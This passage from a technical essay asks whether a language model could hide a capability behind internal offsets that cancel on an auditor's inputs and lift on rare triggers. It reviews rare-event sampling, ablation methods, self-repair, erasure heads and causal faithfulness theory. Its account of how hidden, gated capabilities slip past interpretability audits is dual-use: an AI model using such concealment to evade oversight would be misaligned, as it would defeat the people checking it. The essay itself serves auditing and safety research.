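If n random prompts include no lifting input, the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, that such inputs occur at a rate above roughly 3/n. After a thousand prompts with none, the rate could still be as high as about one in 330. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a service that handles a million requests a day would receive about a hundred lifting inputs daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in deployment because so many people use language models.

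Even when the sample includes a lifting input, the auditor has to look at results for individual prompts. If removing C changes the score by 3 on one prompt out of 30,000 and by nothing on the rest, the average effect is 0.0001, whether or not the auditor takes absolute values first. The largest change on any single prompt is still 3, so checking it would reveal the effect.

Ablating each of 1,000 components on 30,000 prompts would take 30 million runs of the model. Running the intact model on every prompt and ablating only where its score is unusual would take far less compute. The score would show where to look because it rises from 5 to 8 when a prompt lifts the offset, even without ablation. This requires a score that reflects the capability, which an auditor looking for something unknown may not have.

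Increasing the sample size will not reveal an offset that disappears only on inputs outside the auditor's distribution, such as Welsh text when every prompt is in English.

### Searching for the right inputs

If the auditor can find a source where one in ten prompts lifts the offset, 29 prompts from it give a 95% chance of including at least one that does. The source might be a subject, language or file format that was missing or rare in the first sample.

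The search can also be automated. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often transformers with one, two and four layers would rank a given token first. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they established by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, few enough that random sampling would almost never produce the token.

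Their more successful methods used *importance sampling*, which means drawing inputs from a distribution altered to favour those likely to produce the token, then correcting for the alteration. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the altered distribution as in the original, each time it produces the token counts as a thousandth of a hit. These methods generally beat those that extrapolated from the model's activations on random inputs, and both kinds beat random sampling.

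One version adjusts the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token tends to raise the target output's logit. It can miss behaviour that depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two matching. A second version changes one token at a time but scores the whole input. Both require the target output to be specified, and both work better when inputs close to a successful one already raise that output's logit.

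A gated offset may or may not provide this guidance. In the formula from the previous section, a half-lifted gate gives a score of 6.5, so a search could follow the rise from 5. If the gate stays fully on until one exact combination of words appears, every near miss scores 5, and the search has little advantage over guessing. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that importance sampling will probably fail to produce a positive estimate where triggering inputs are hard to find.

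An auditor who found one lifting input would know that the capability exists, but not how often users would encounter it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that finding one failure doesn't establish its probability.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses that second question without finding the rarest cases. It measures how likely each query in a modest test set is to produce a behaviour under repeated sampling, then extrapolates to the much larger number of queries in deployment. The forecast requires test queries that are representative of later ones. It would probably also fail for a very sharp gate, since the tested queries would show no trend to extrapolate.

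### How much do published results depend on the settings?

The evidence here is mostly about circuits rather than single null results. Researchers test a circuit by keeping its components and ablating the rest of the network. If the behaviour survives, they conclude that the rest wasn't very important. An auditor makes much the same inference from a null result.

Miller and colleagues repeated such a test in 2024 on the best-known example, a circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. The original researchers mean-ablated everything outside the circuit and found that 87% of the logit difference remained. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they ablated individual connections instead of whole components, with a median well over 100% in one setup. The figures were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated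 at every token position rather than only at those the circuit left out. The order of the two names also made a systematic difference.

The score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.5, or 70%. Computing the percentages first gives 50% and 150%, which average to 100%. In the GPT-2 circuit, some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model fairly well on average but poorly on many individual prompts, which an auditor would have most reason to examine.

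These results leave open whether a higher score at least identifies the better of two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. For most tasks, they then judged which circuit was better by how often it gave the full model's answers on new prompts.

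Among circuits that four automatic search methods had found in pretrained language models, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 18.0% of pairs under resampling, 27.6% under mean ablation and 41.2% under zero ablation. Changing the metric hardly helped, as the error rate under resampling was 16.4% with logit differences and 17.6% with probability differences. Among circuits made by editing a known circuit for comparing years, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs, and in those pairs the higher-ranked circuit scored about 26 percentage points below the other on average.

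Geng and colleagues attribute the errors partly to ablation changing the inputs that the remaining components receive. They chose 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the original signals without changing the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases, including on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they considered was enough. Those 60 cases are more striking than the total of 96, because the search could try up to 50 restorations per case and some restored most of the context.

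Geng and colleagues used resampling to decide which circuit was better, which probably favours resampling in their comparison of replacement values. Still, zero ablation does seem to disturb the rest of the network more, though it also most reliably exposes a constant contribution like M's. An auditor has good reason to use both methods and to investigate components for which their results differ.

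### How much do they depend on the data?

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were. Five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, had to copy from sequences of unrelated words. For example, after A B C D … A B C, the answer is D. For each model, the researchers tested four bands of word frequency and a mixed control, with three random samples of each, which gave 75 circuits in total. Their search procedure removes a connection whenever doing so changes the output by less than a threshold, so each removal amounts to a null result.

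The null results were not very repeatable. In the largest model, two circuits from the same word-frequency band shared only 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Drawing a new sample of words from the same band therefore changed the list of "unimportant" connections almost as much as switching to a different band.

Most of these differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. Connections that appeared in only one condition improved performance in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the procedure picks one of many interchangeable circuits. A connection's null result in an audit may therefore depend on which other connections the procedure has already removed.

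But word frequency sometimes affected how well a circuit worked on other words. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, while circuits found with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. An auditor who tested only common words would have discarded connections that help with rare ones. The researchers think the accuracy gap arose because the rare-word circuits were larger. On a second task, which tested grammatical agreement, the pattern reversed in four of the five models.

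The threshold also strongly affected which connections survived. Moving to the next value in the researchers' series made a circuit two or three times larger or smaller. Their main conclusion is a null result, since they found no reliable evidence of different computations for different word frequencies. Their test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also trained small models to use two different rules and confirmed that the procedure could tell the rules apart. An auditor could similarly try a procedure on a known mechanism before relying on its null results.

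In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to make the choice of components depend less on the sample. They run a search method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples. They certify a component as in the circuit if the estimated probability of selecting it exceeds a threshold τ, and as out if the estimated probability of rejecting it exceeds τ. They treat the remaining components as undecided and leave them out of the final circuit.

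With 99.9% confidence, certified decisions stay the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

and p is the probability of dropping each example from a subset. With their usual settings for image models, τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. Larger datasets allowed values up to 59. On three GPT-2 tasks, the certified circuits used 38% to 75% fewer connections than uncertified ones and were just as accurate on prompts like those used to find them.

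This stability can be a disadvantage for an auditor looking for a rarely active mechanism. If the procedure certifies C as out with r = 59, adding 59 prompts on which the offset lifts would still leave C out. The undecided components may be more useful, because their selection depends on which examples are in the subset. Anani and colleagues examined some of these components in an image classifier's circuit for digital watches and found mostly neurons that responded to things that appear alongside watches, such as hands and wrists. They had good reason to drop these from an explanation of how the model recognises watches, but an auditor would want to know what else such components respond to.

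## How much offsetting has been measured in ordinary language models?

The best-known example of components working against each other is in the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary. Researchers call this task *indirect object identification* (IOI) because the model has to name the person who receives something. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit, which contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

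Some of these heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. *S-inhibition heads* then turn later heads' attention away from "John", and three *name mover heads* copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

*Negative name mover heads* write in the opposite direction to the name movers, which lowers the logit for "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculated that this helps the model avoid confident mistakes, which training penalises heavily. *Backup name mover heads* do little to move the name in normal operation, but take over when a researcher removes the name movers. So this small circuit appears to contain both an opposing component, like M in the first invented network, and a backup.

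### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) looked for similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model. The study used 1,209 prompts that required the model to recall a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays.

They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the most likely next token, and its total effect on the same logit under resample ablation. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

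To find out why, they ablated one attention layer at a time and recorded how the direct effects of later layers changed. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs had been lowering the logit of the token the model was about to output, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the lost logit. The MLPs mattered more deeper in the network. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLPs that lowered the logit by less than before, and very little came from attention layers that raised it by more.

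A toy model in the same paper separates the two responses. A component outputs x, which normally equals some input u, and a later component adds f to it:

- Erasure: f = −x. The sum is 0 whether or not the first component works.
- Self-repair: f = 0 while the first component works, and f = u when it doesn't. The sum is u either way.

The first component has a total effect of zero in both erasure and self-repair. Erasure corresponds to C and M. Self-repair corresponds to a full backup, which leaves the behaviour visible, so only erasure could help to conceal a capability.

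Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Whole attention layers are large units, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models, using up to a million tokens of the kind of text on which the models had trained. They defined

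self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but on average it was incomplete, so ablating a head still caused a small, noticeable drop in performance. The amount of self-repair varied enormously across tokens, from almost none to more than the head's original contribution, in which case the model did better without the head. For one head in Pythia-410M, the head's contribution on a token had no clear relation to the effect of removing it. They suggest that the model may repair some heads' direct effects almost fully.

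Part of this repair comes from the final normalization step rather than from any later head or MLP. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If a head writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they had to cap extreme values to get this figure and regard it as a rough indication. Zero ablation changed the size of the stream the most, and it could even raise the correct logit when the removed head had been contributing to that logit.

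The rest involved changes in later components, including a mechanism that Rushing and Nanda call *anti-erasure*. In their example, a component adds x to a logit, and a later one reads it and subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. This works like the first invented network, except that 70% of the effect is cancelled instead of all of it.

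Much of the anti-erasure came from small sets of neurons in the last MLP. After one head in Pythia-160M was ablated, the neuron that compensated most usually lowered the correct logit less than it had before. But the neurons differed from prompt to prompt. No neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. An auditor who averaged each neuron's effect over many prompts could therefore miss the offsetting even if it was substantial on every prompt.

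### Heads that erase earlier heads

Erasure may have an ordinary use. The residual stream has limited room, so clearing information that later components no longer need could free some of it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a transformer with four layers. They measured how much of a head's output b remained in the residual stream a with the *projection ratio*

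(a · b) / ‖b‖²

A ratio of 1 means the stream contains all of the head's output, and a ratio of 0 means none of it remains in that direction. A later component with a negative ratio is writing in the opposite direction to the head's output.

For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention heads, where it fell almost to 0. Six of the eight heads in that layer consistently wrote in the direction opposite to the first-layer head's output. Together they erased a median of 90.7% of that output, with the middle half of cases between 70% and 113%.

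Janiak and colleagues then subtracted the first head's output from what the six heads copied forward, leaving the rest of the stream unchanged. This raised the ratio after the third layer's attention from 0.12 to 0.91. The six heads were therefore responding to the first head, as M responds to C, rather than writing a fixed signal that happened to oppose it.

The 90.7% measures how much of a vector disappeared, not how much of an effect on behaviour was cancelled. Janiak and colleagues also measured contributions to the logit difference between the two most likely tokens, and found that the erasing heads removed about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution. Components that read the first head's output before its erasure could still pass on information from it, so the head may be useful even if its direct contribution vanishes.

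The direct contribution could also mislead. On a prompt ending "either on the top or on the", the first head appeared to favour "bottom" over "top". This apparent preference was just as strong when the researchers replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, so it didn't come from the prompt. A large direct effect that later components cancel may therefore be a by-product of communication between components rather than a suppressed ability. The study covers one head in a very small model, and the researchers ask for more research on whether the result generalises.

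### A pure effect and an interaction

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, examined what patching a single component measures. Their result starts from four runs of the model. Let a be the normal prompt, a′ an altered one, and H a head. The score Y is:

- Y(a) on the normal prompt
- Y(a′) on the altered prompt
- Y(a, H(a′)) on the normal prompt, with H's output copied from the altered one
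- Y(a′, H(a)) on the altered prompt, with H's output copied from the normal one

The usual test asks how much the normal run loses when it receives the head's altered output:

measured effect = Y(a) − Y(a, H(a′))

The reverse test asks how much the altered run gains when it receives the head's normal output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the *pure indirect effect*, or pure effect for short:

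pure effect = Y(a′, H(a)) − Y(a′)

These are the tests of necessity and sufficiency that Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish. Subtracting the pure effect from the measured effect gives

interaction = Y(a) − Y(a, H(a′)) − Y(a′, H(a)) + Y(a′)

so that

measured effect = pure effect + interaction.

This is an algebraic identity and needs no assumptions about the network. The head's output changes by the same amount in both tests, but everything that bypasses the head comes from the normal prompt in the usual test and from the altered prompt in the reverse test. Transformers always have such a bypass because the residual stream carries earlier outputs past every component.

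Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the head's output) × (change in the bypass) × (greatest curvature of the later layers)

The two changes are the lengths of the vectors by which the outputs differ between the prompts. "Curvature" is the largest second derivative of the score in the relevant region, which measures how far the later layers depart from linearity. If the later layers only add up what they receive, the interaction is zero.

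The researchers then measured these quantities on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each altered prompt had the same template as the normal one, but used new names and repeated none of them. The averages for some of the circuit's heads, in units of the logit difference, were:

| Head (layer, number) | Role | Pure effect | Interaction | Measured effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
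| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | +0.821 | −0.443 | +0.378 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| L5H5 | Detects the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |

An auditor who relied on the usual test would underrate the two heads with the largest pure effects. L9H9 ranks first of all 144 heads by pure effect, but the interaction removes almost nine-tenths of that effect, so the head ranks only twelfth by measured effect. L9H6 ranks second by pure effect, but patching it improved the model's performance on the task.

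Relying on the pure effect would cause different mistakes. L8H6 and L5H5 have almost no pure effect, though patching either one lowers the logit difference by more than 1. They depend on the repeated name and on other heads that respond to it, and the altered prompt has no repeated name.

L9H9's interaction might partly reflect other name movers that already do the same job on the normal prompt, or the rescaling before the logits, so it doesn't show that other heads cancel 2.281 of its contribution. The interaction also depends on the altered prompt. When the altered prompt only swapped the two names, ranking heads by pure effect gave nearly the same order as ranking them by measured effect (rank correlation 0.92). With new names the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium, a larger model, to 0.15.

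A perfect offset could also have no interaction in this sense. Suppose C contributes 3 on the normal prompt and 1 on the altered one, and M always subtracts what C adds. Copying C's output in either direction leaves the score unchanged, so the measured effect, the pure effect and the interaction are all zero. A small interaction therefore doesn't rule out offsetting routes from C.

### Interactions between components

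The interaction between C and M does show up if the auditor ablates both. For any two components A and B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define a *cross-interaction* by

effect of ablating both = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

where an effect is the resulting fall in the score. In the first invented network, the effects are 0 for C, −3 for M and 0 for both, so the cross-interaction is +3. The redundant pair also gives +3, from effects of 0, 0 and 3. A positive cross-interaction shows that each component matters more once the other is gone, but the auditor needs the single effects as well to tell opposition from redundancy.

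One example comes from a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes year ranges with a later year. Ablating one early MLP lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this difference, called the cross-interaction, to an overlap in what the two MLPs do.

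Their largest group result is in the opposite direction. Replacing the outputs of the IOI circuit's 26 heads with their values on the altered prompt lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and the drop was smaller than with the 26 heads on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

The 118 heads outside the circuit explain the difference. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 once the circuit was removed, so the cross-interaction between the two groups was −2.52. The outside heads helped the model when the circuit was present and pushed it towards the wrong name when it was absent. This isn't self-repair, because if the outside heads had been making up for the missing circuit, ablating them would have made performance worse.

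An auditor therefore can't assume that ablating a large group has at least as much effect as ablating any smaller group inside it. Artificial test networks may not reveal this problem, since 99 of the 129 compiled Tracr programs that the researchers tested had essentially no interaction for any component.

### Ablation as a dose

An ordinary ablation compares only two conditions, so it can't show whether a later component switched on when the signal disappeared or was already responding in proportion to it. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore varied how much of the signal they removed.

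The models judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The score was the *verdict margin*, the average logit of words for the right verdict minus the average for the wrong one. In each of four models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families), the study found one or two neurons, called the *core*, that carried much of the verdict. Replacing the core's value with its value from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's total effect on the verdict.

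They then put every possible setting of a core neuron on one scale. Let m be the midpoint between the neuron's activity on the two statements, and let d be half the difference, the normal value minus the partner's. Setting the neuron to a value v gives a *dose* of

λ = (v − m) / d

The normal model has λ = +1. At λ = 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it takes the value it has on the partner statement.

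In an invented example, a neuron's activity is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Then m is 3 and d is 1, so zero ablation gives λ = −3, which reverses the signal and triples it. If the activities on another pair are 3 and −3, zero ablation gives λ = 0 and removes the signal. Zero ablation can therefore be a very different intervention on different pairs, even for the same neuron. Mean ablation gives λ near 0 on average, but λ can still be far from 0 on individual pairs. For the IOI name mover L9H6, λ fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of pairs.

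To measure how a later unit responds, the researchers nest one intervention inside another:

1. Set the core to a chosen dose on the original statement and record the verdict margin.
2. Run the partner statement with the core at the mirror-image value, on the other side of the midpoint, and record the later unit's activity.
3. Repeat the first run, but give the later unit the activity recorded in the second.

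The later unit's contribution at that dose is the margin in the first run minus the margin in the third. Both runs have the same altered core, so the core's own effect cancels in the subtraction. A positive contribution supports the verdict, and a negative one opposes it.

The researchers fitted a straight line to these contributions:

contribution = own + γλ

Here γ is how strongly the unit's contribution follows the core's signal, and "own" is what it contributes when the core carries no signal. For one neuron in the Gemma model, own was about −0.33 on true statements and γ was about −0.73. The line gives:

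| Dose | Core's signal | Neuron's contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | Normal | −1.06 |
| 0 | Removed | −0.33 |
| −1 | Reversed | +0.40 |

Removing the signal restores 0.73 of the margin, which would count as compensation in an ordinary ablation. But the neuron still pushes against the verdict, only less than it did in the normal model.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units that the core could influence, most of them smaller than a head or an MLP. Of these, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. They call the 52 with negative slopes *counterweights* and the 16 with positive slopes *relays*. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the cutoff after correction for multiple tests.

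The ratio of counterweights to relays doesn't show how common counterweights are in general, because the researchers chose units whose weights strongly raised or lowered the logits of words related to truth and falsity. They fixed this list before running any doses, so they couldn't have picked units to fit the results, but other units might give a different mix.

### How good is the straight line?

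The researchers fitted each line to measurements at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the range of the unit's response. The lines explained from 65% (for Mistral) to 91% (for Llama) of the variation in the new measurements.

This is good evidence that the response is smooth, but weaker evidence that it is linear. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, where almost any smooth curve would fit reasonably well. Joining the nearest measured points reduced the squared error, weighted by measurement precision, by a factor of about four, and a quadratic curve reduced it by a factor of about six. The curvature was small, but the measurements were precise enough to detect it. The responses levelled off beyond −1, so the researchers couldn't test the line by extending it.

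The mirrored design probably favours a straight line too. If a unit's response to the core is curved, comparing two runs on opposite sides of the midpoint cancels the part of the curve that is symmetrical about that midpoint. The IOI test is consistent with this. Of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, seven followed the line when the reference value came from the normal model, and all ten did with the mirrored reference.

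In that IOI test, Ahmad and colleagues used the name movers L9H9 and L9H6 as the core. All seven heads that followed the line were counterweights. The negative name mover L10H7 had a slope of −0.886, seven times the next largest. None of the 12 heads that the intervention couldn't reach passed the test. This contrast is a little fragile, because leaving out the measurement at the normal dose made one unreachable head pass and two reachable ones fail.

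The main study covers one task, and the verdict is taken from a single token. The researchers leave open how their findings apply to other tasks, especially those where the model writes longer text. The IOI experiment adds a second task and a fifth model but covers only ten heads.

### Does compensation switch on, or was it there all along?

The two 2026 papers study the same task and several of the same heads, so we can compare their results. For each head, the table gives the effect Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured with the three name movers intact and then with them ablated, and the slope from Ahmad and colleagues.

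| Head | Label | Effect with name movers | Effect without them | Slope γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L10H7 | Negative | −1.25 | +0.27 | −0.886 |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.127 |
| L10H2 | Backup | +0.05 | +0.31 | −0.084 |
| L10H6 | Backup | +0.18 | +0.27 | −0.012 (not reliable) |
| L10H10 | Backup | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.018 |
| L10H1 | Backup | +0.11 | +0.13 | −0.004 (not reliable) |

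One method replaces the outputs of three name movers with their outputs on prompts with new names, and the other adjusts two of them by graded amounts. With both methods, the same three heads respond most, in the same order. The two with the largest responses already worked against the right answer before any intervention, which supports the view that much of the compensation is pre-existing opposition.

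But if these two heads had only stopped opposing the correct name, their effects would have risen no higher than zero, and both ended up helping. There is a plausible explanation for L10H7. According to Ahmad and colleagues, earlier work by McDougall and colleagues found that this head suppresses whichever token the model is currently predicting. Once the name movers are gone, that token may more often be the wrong name, so suppressing it would help the correct one.

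L10H2 is harder to classify. In the intact model it already helped slightly, and it helped more after the ablation. Its slope is negative, so Ahmad and colleagues count it as a counterweight, but this doesn't mean that it opposes the answer overall. Two units with the same slope can behave quite differently:

| Invented unit | Contribution at λ = +1 | Contribution at λ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own = 0, γ = −1 | −1 | 0 |
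| Own = +1, γ = −1 | 0 | +1 |

The first unit reduces its opposition to the behaviour, and the second looks like an idle backup that takes over. Both respond in proportion to the signal, without needing a switch that detects damage. A linear response can therefore rule out a sudden switch, but it doesn't show whether a unit opposes the behaviour in the normal model. Whether it does matters more to an auditor, because ablating the first unit alone changes the score and ablating the second alone doesn't.

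Some compensation looks more like a backup. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As they were removed, copy-suppression heads, which resemble L10H7, almost completely stopped suppressing, and backup heads contributed more. In a second experiment, the researchers removed the retrieval heads' output only from the direct input to selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads barely responded. The two groups therefore seem to respond to different changes, and losing that direct input is not enough to trigger the backup heads.

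The heads labelled "backup" also behave in several different ways. After removing the name movers, Wang and colleagues chose eight heads whose contribution to the logit difference passed a 2% threshold, and found that only four of them behaved much like name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found that three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working.

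*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of the backup heads as a group. It scored each head in GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating it in the intact model, then by how much that effect grew once the three name movers were removed. A randomly chosen backup head outscored a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time on the first score and 94% of the time on the second. The two papers may not conflict, because the effect of ablating a head can grow more than it does for most other heads and still grow very little.

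Rushing and Nanda propose an explanation that doesn't require a dedicated backup system. Under their *iterative inference* hypothesis, many components correct whatever errors remain in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer. If an earlier head fails to make a correction, a later head that can make it does so. They report that the IOI circuit's backup heads move names on more general text, so these heads also have a function in the undamaged model. But they also note evidence against the hypothesis, including that other components don't seem to compensate for the loss of some basic heads.

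### How close do these offsets come to concealment?

Partial offsets seem to be common in ordinary language models. Researchers have found them in whole layers, heads and single neurons across several model families, though no one trained the models to produce them. They can also be large enough to affect an audit. With a threshold of 0.3, an auditor would record a null result for L9H9, even though it has the largest pure effect in GPT-2 small on this task.

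That result would mislead the auditor about the head, but the model would still name Mary. Every study here began with something the model visibly did, such as completing a sentence or recalling a fact, and then looked for the components responsible. None found a capability that was hidden on the tested inputs because two routes cancelled each other, but appeared on other inputs where they did not.

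The variation between prompts shows that the balance between a component and whatever offsets it depends on the input, so something in these networks already does part of what a gate would have to do. But haphazard variation would tend to expose a component rather than hide it, because the offset would fail on some of the auditor's own prompts.

These studies are only weak evidence that such offsets don't exist, since none of them searched for one. Rushing and Nanda expect incomplete repair to do limited harm to circuits research, because the most important components have much larger effects than the rest and still stand out when repair substantially reduces those effects. They make an exception for borderline components, which researchers might wrongly include or exclude. Auditors have less reason to be reassured, because a component that matters only on rare inputs could easily look borderline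 or unimportant on the inputs in the audit.

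## Could training or deliberate design produce a concealing offset?

Ordinary models contain many partial offsets, but to conceal a capability, an offset would have to be almost complete on the auditor's inputs and fail on others. A well-known statistical argument implies that exact cancellation almost never happens by chance. It gives weaker grounds for ruling out near cancellation, and it doesn't cover systems that some process has adjusted for balance. Training adjusts a network's weights, so it could produce a concealing offset if something in the process favours one.

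### Why exact cancellation is improbable

In the first invented network, C's direct route has strength w and the opposing route through M has strength v. On ordinary inputs, where the gate holds, the two routes cancel exactly only if v = w. If we plot every possible pair of strengths as a point in a square, the pairs that cancel form a diagonal line. A line has no area, so a randomly chosen point has zero probability of falling on it.

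Spirtes and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear systems with normally distributed noise. Meek (2013), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, which first appeared in 1995, extended it to systems whose variables take a limited number of values. The proof has three steps:

1. An independence that the causal graph doesn't imply can hold only if some polynomial in the parameters equals zero. In Hesslow's example of the pill and thrombosis, the polynomial is αβ − γ.
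2. The polynomial isn't zero everywhere, so the parameter values that make it zero fill no volume. Mathematicians say that they have *measure zero*.
3. A graph has only finitely many such independences, and a finite number of sets with no volume still have no volume when combined.

It follows that if the parameters come from any smooth probability distribution, the chance of an exact offset is zero.

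Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, extend the result to much wider classes of system. They show that, for any causal graph, the faithful distributions are *open* (any small enough change to a faithful distribution leaves it faithful) and *dense* (every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it). Some tiny change would therefore always break an exact offset.

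These theorems don't transfer directly to neural networks, because a network's components are deterministic functions of its input, and Boeken and colleagues list deterministic relations as another source of unfaithfulness. The argument that exact cancellation is unlikely to arise by chance also doesn't apply to dormant mechanisms. A common type of neuron outputs exactly zero whenever its total input is negative. If that input is well below zero on every test prompt, small changes to the weights leave the output at zero, so a mechanism can easily be dormant throughout testing by chance.

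### Near cancellation

An auditor who uses a threshold can record a null result even when the cancellation is only approximate. Meek concluded that the interesting problems for inferring causes from data concern near violations of faithfulness. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) calls the measure-zero argument perhaps the most powerful and frequently used defence of faithfulness, but adds that if the parameters have no upper limit, lowering the threshold may not make the set of near violations arbitrarily small.

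Suppose we draw w and v independently and uniformly between −3 and 3, and the auditor ignores changes smaller than 0.25. Then C gives a null result in about 8% of draws. In about two-thirds of those, w is larger than 1 in absolute value, so C has a substantial direct effect.

That is the chance for a single prompt. If we drew new values for every prompt, the chance of ten null results in a row would be about one in 76 billion. In a real network the same weights act on every prompt, so a balance that held on one prompt would be much more likely to hold on the next. How much more likely depends on how M responds to the rest of its input.

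Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how common near violations of faithfulness are in random linear systems. They drew each causal coefficient uniformly between −1 and 1. They then tested a version of λ-strong faithfulness in which the minimum correlation, λ, also applies to correlations that remain after adjusting for other variables. In systems of ten variables, each directly connected to about two others, nearly all violated the condition at λ = 0.1, about 90% did at 0.01, and about 70% did at 0.001.

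These percentages overstate the risk to an ablation audit. A system counts as failing if any one of its correlations is too small, and ten variables have up to 11,520 correlations to check (45 pairs, each with 256 possible sets of other variables to adjust for). An ablation audit makes far fewer comparisons because it measures only total effects. Also, many correlations are small because a coefficient is small, not because pathways cancel.

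To separate weak effects from cancelling ones, Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations with every coefficient at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in absolute value. This greatly reduced the violations in trees, where only one path joins any two variables and nothing can cancel. It made hardly any difference in graphs where one variable affects another through many intermediate variables. For coefficients anywhere between −1 and 1, the researchers also proved minimum rates of violation, which for ten variables are:

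- Tree: 1 − (1 − λ)⁹, or 8.6% at λ = 0.01
- One source, eight intermediate variables and one outcome: 1 − (1 − λ)¹⁰³², or more than 99.99% at λ = 0.01

According to *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024), later work on non-linear models confirmed Uhler and colleagues' results.

A transformer is much more like the second graph than the first. If it has 12 layers, each with attention followed by an MLP, the first attention layer's output can pass through any combination of the 23 later blocks, which gives 2²³, or about 8.4 million, routes to the output. With so many routes, a small total effect is poor evidence that the individual routes are weak. The number of routes doesn't in itself make the total effect small, though, because a sum of many random contributions isn't usually close to zero.

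### Systems that cancel for a reason

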